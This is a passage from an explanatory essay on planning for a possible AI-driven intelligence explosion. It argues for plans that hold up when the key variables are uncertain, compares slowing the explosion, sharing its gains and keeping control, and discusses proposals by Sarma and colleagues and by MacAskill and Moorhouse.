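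People can plan without knowing which variable will be decisive. Suppose one plan is worth 10 if the list of key variables is right and nothing if it is wrong, while another is worth 7 either way. The second plan is better if there is more than a 30% chance that the list is wrong, whatever is missing from it.

This can also change which variable deserves attention. In the invented example, speed never has the largest effect, yet a slow explosion improves all four outcomes. Sharing the gains raises median income far more but slightly lowers the average. Keeping control improves all four outcomes more than a slow explosion does, but no government can simply decide to keep control. Governments might be able to slow an explosion, if they can agree to.

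Sarma and colleagues also recommend preparing for a range of futures and deciding in advance what evidence should prompt a change of plan. One of their examples is AI systems automating more than half of AI research. They concede that in the fastest cases there may be no time to wait for such evidence.

A plan that works in every listed case may be worthless in one that nobody thought of, which is a reason to keep some money, people and legal authority uncommitted. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to build AI tools that improve collective decisions has a similar advantage, because people could use the tools on an unforeseen problem, although the tools could also help whoever caused it.
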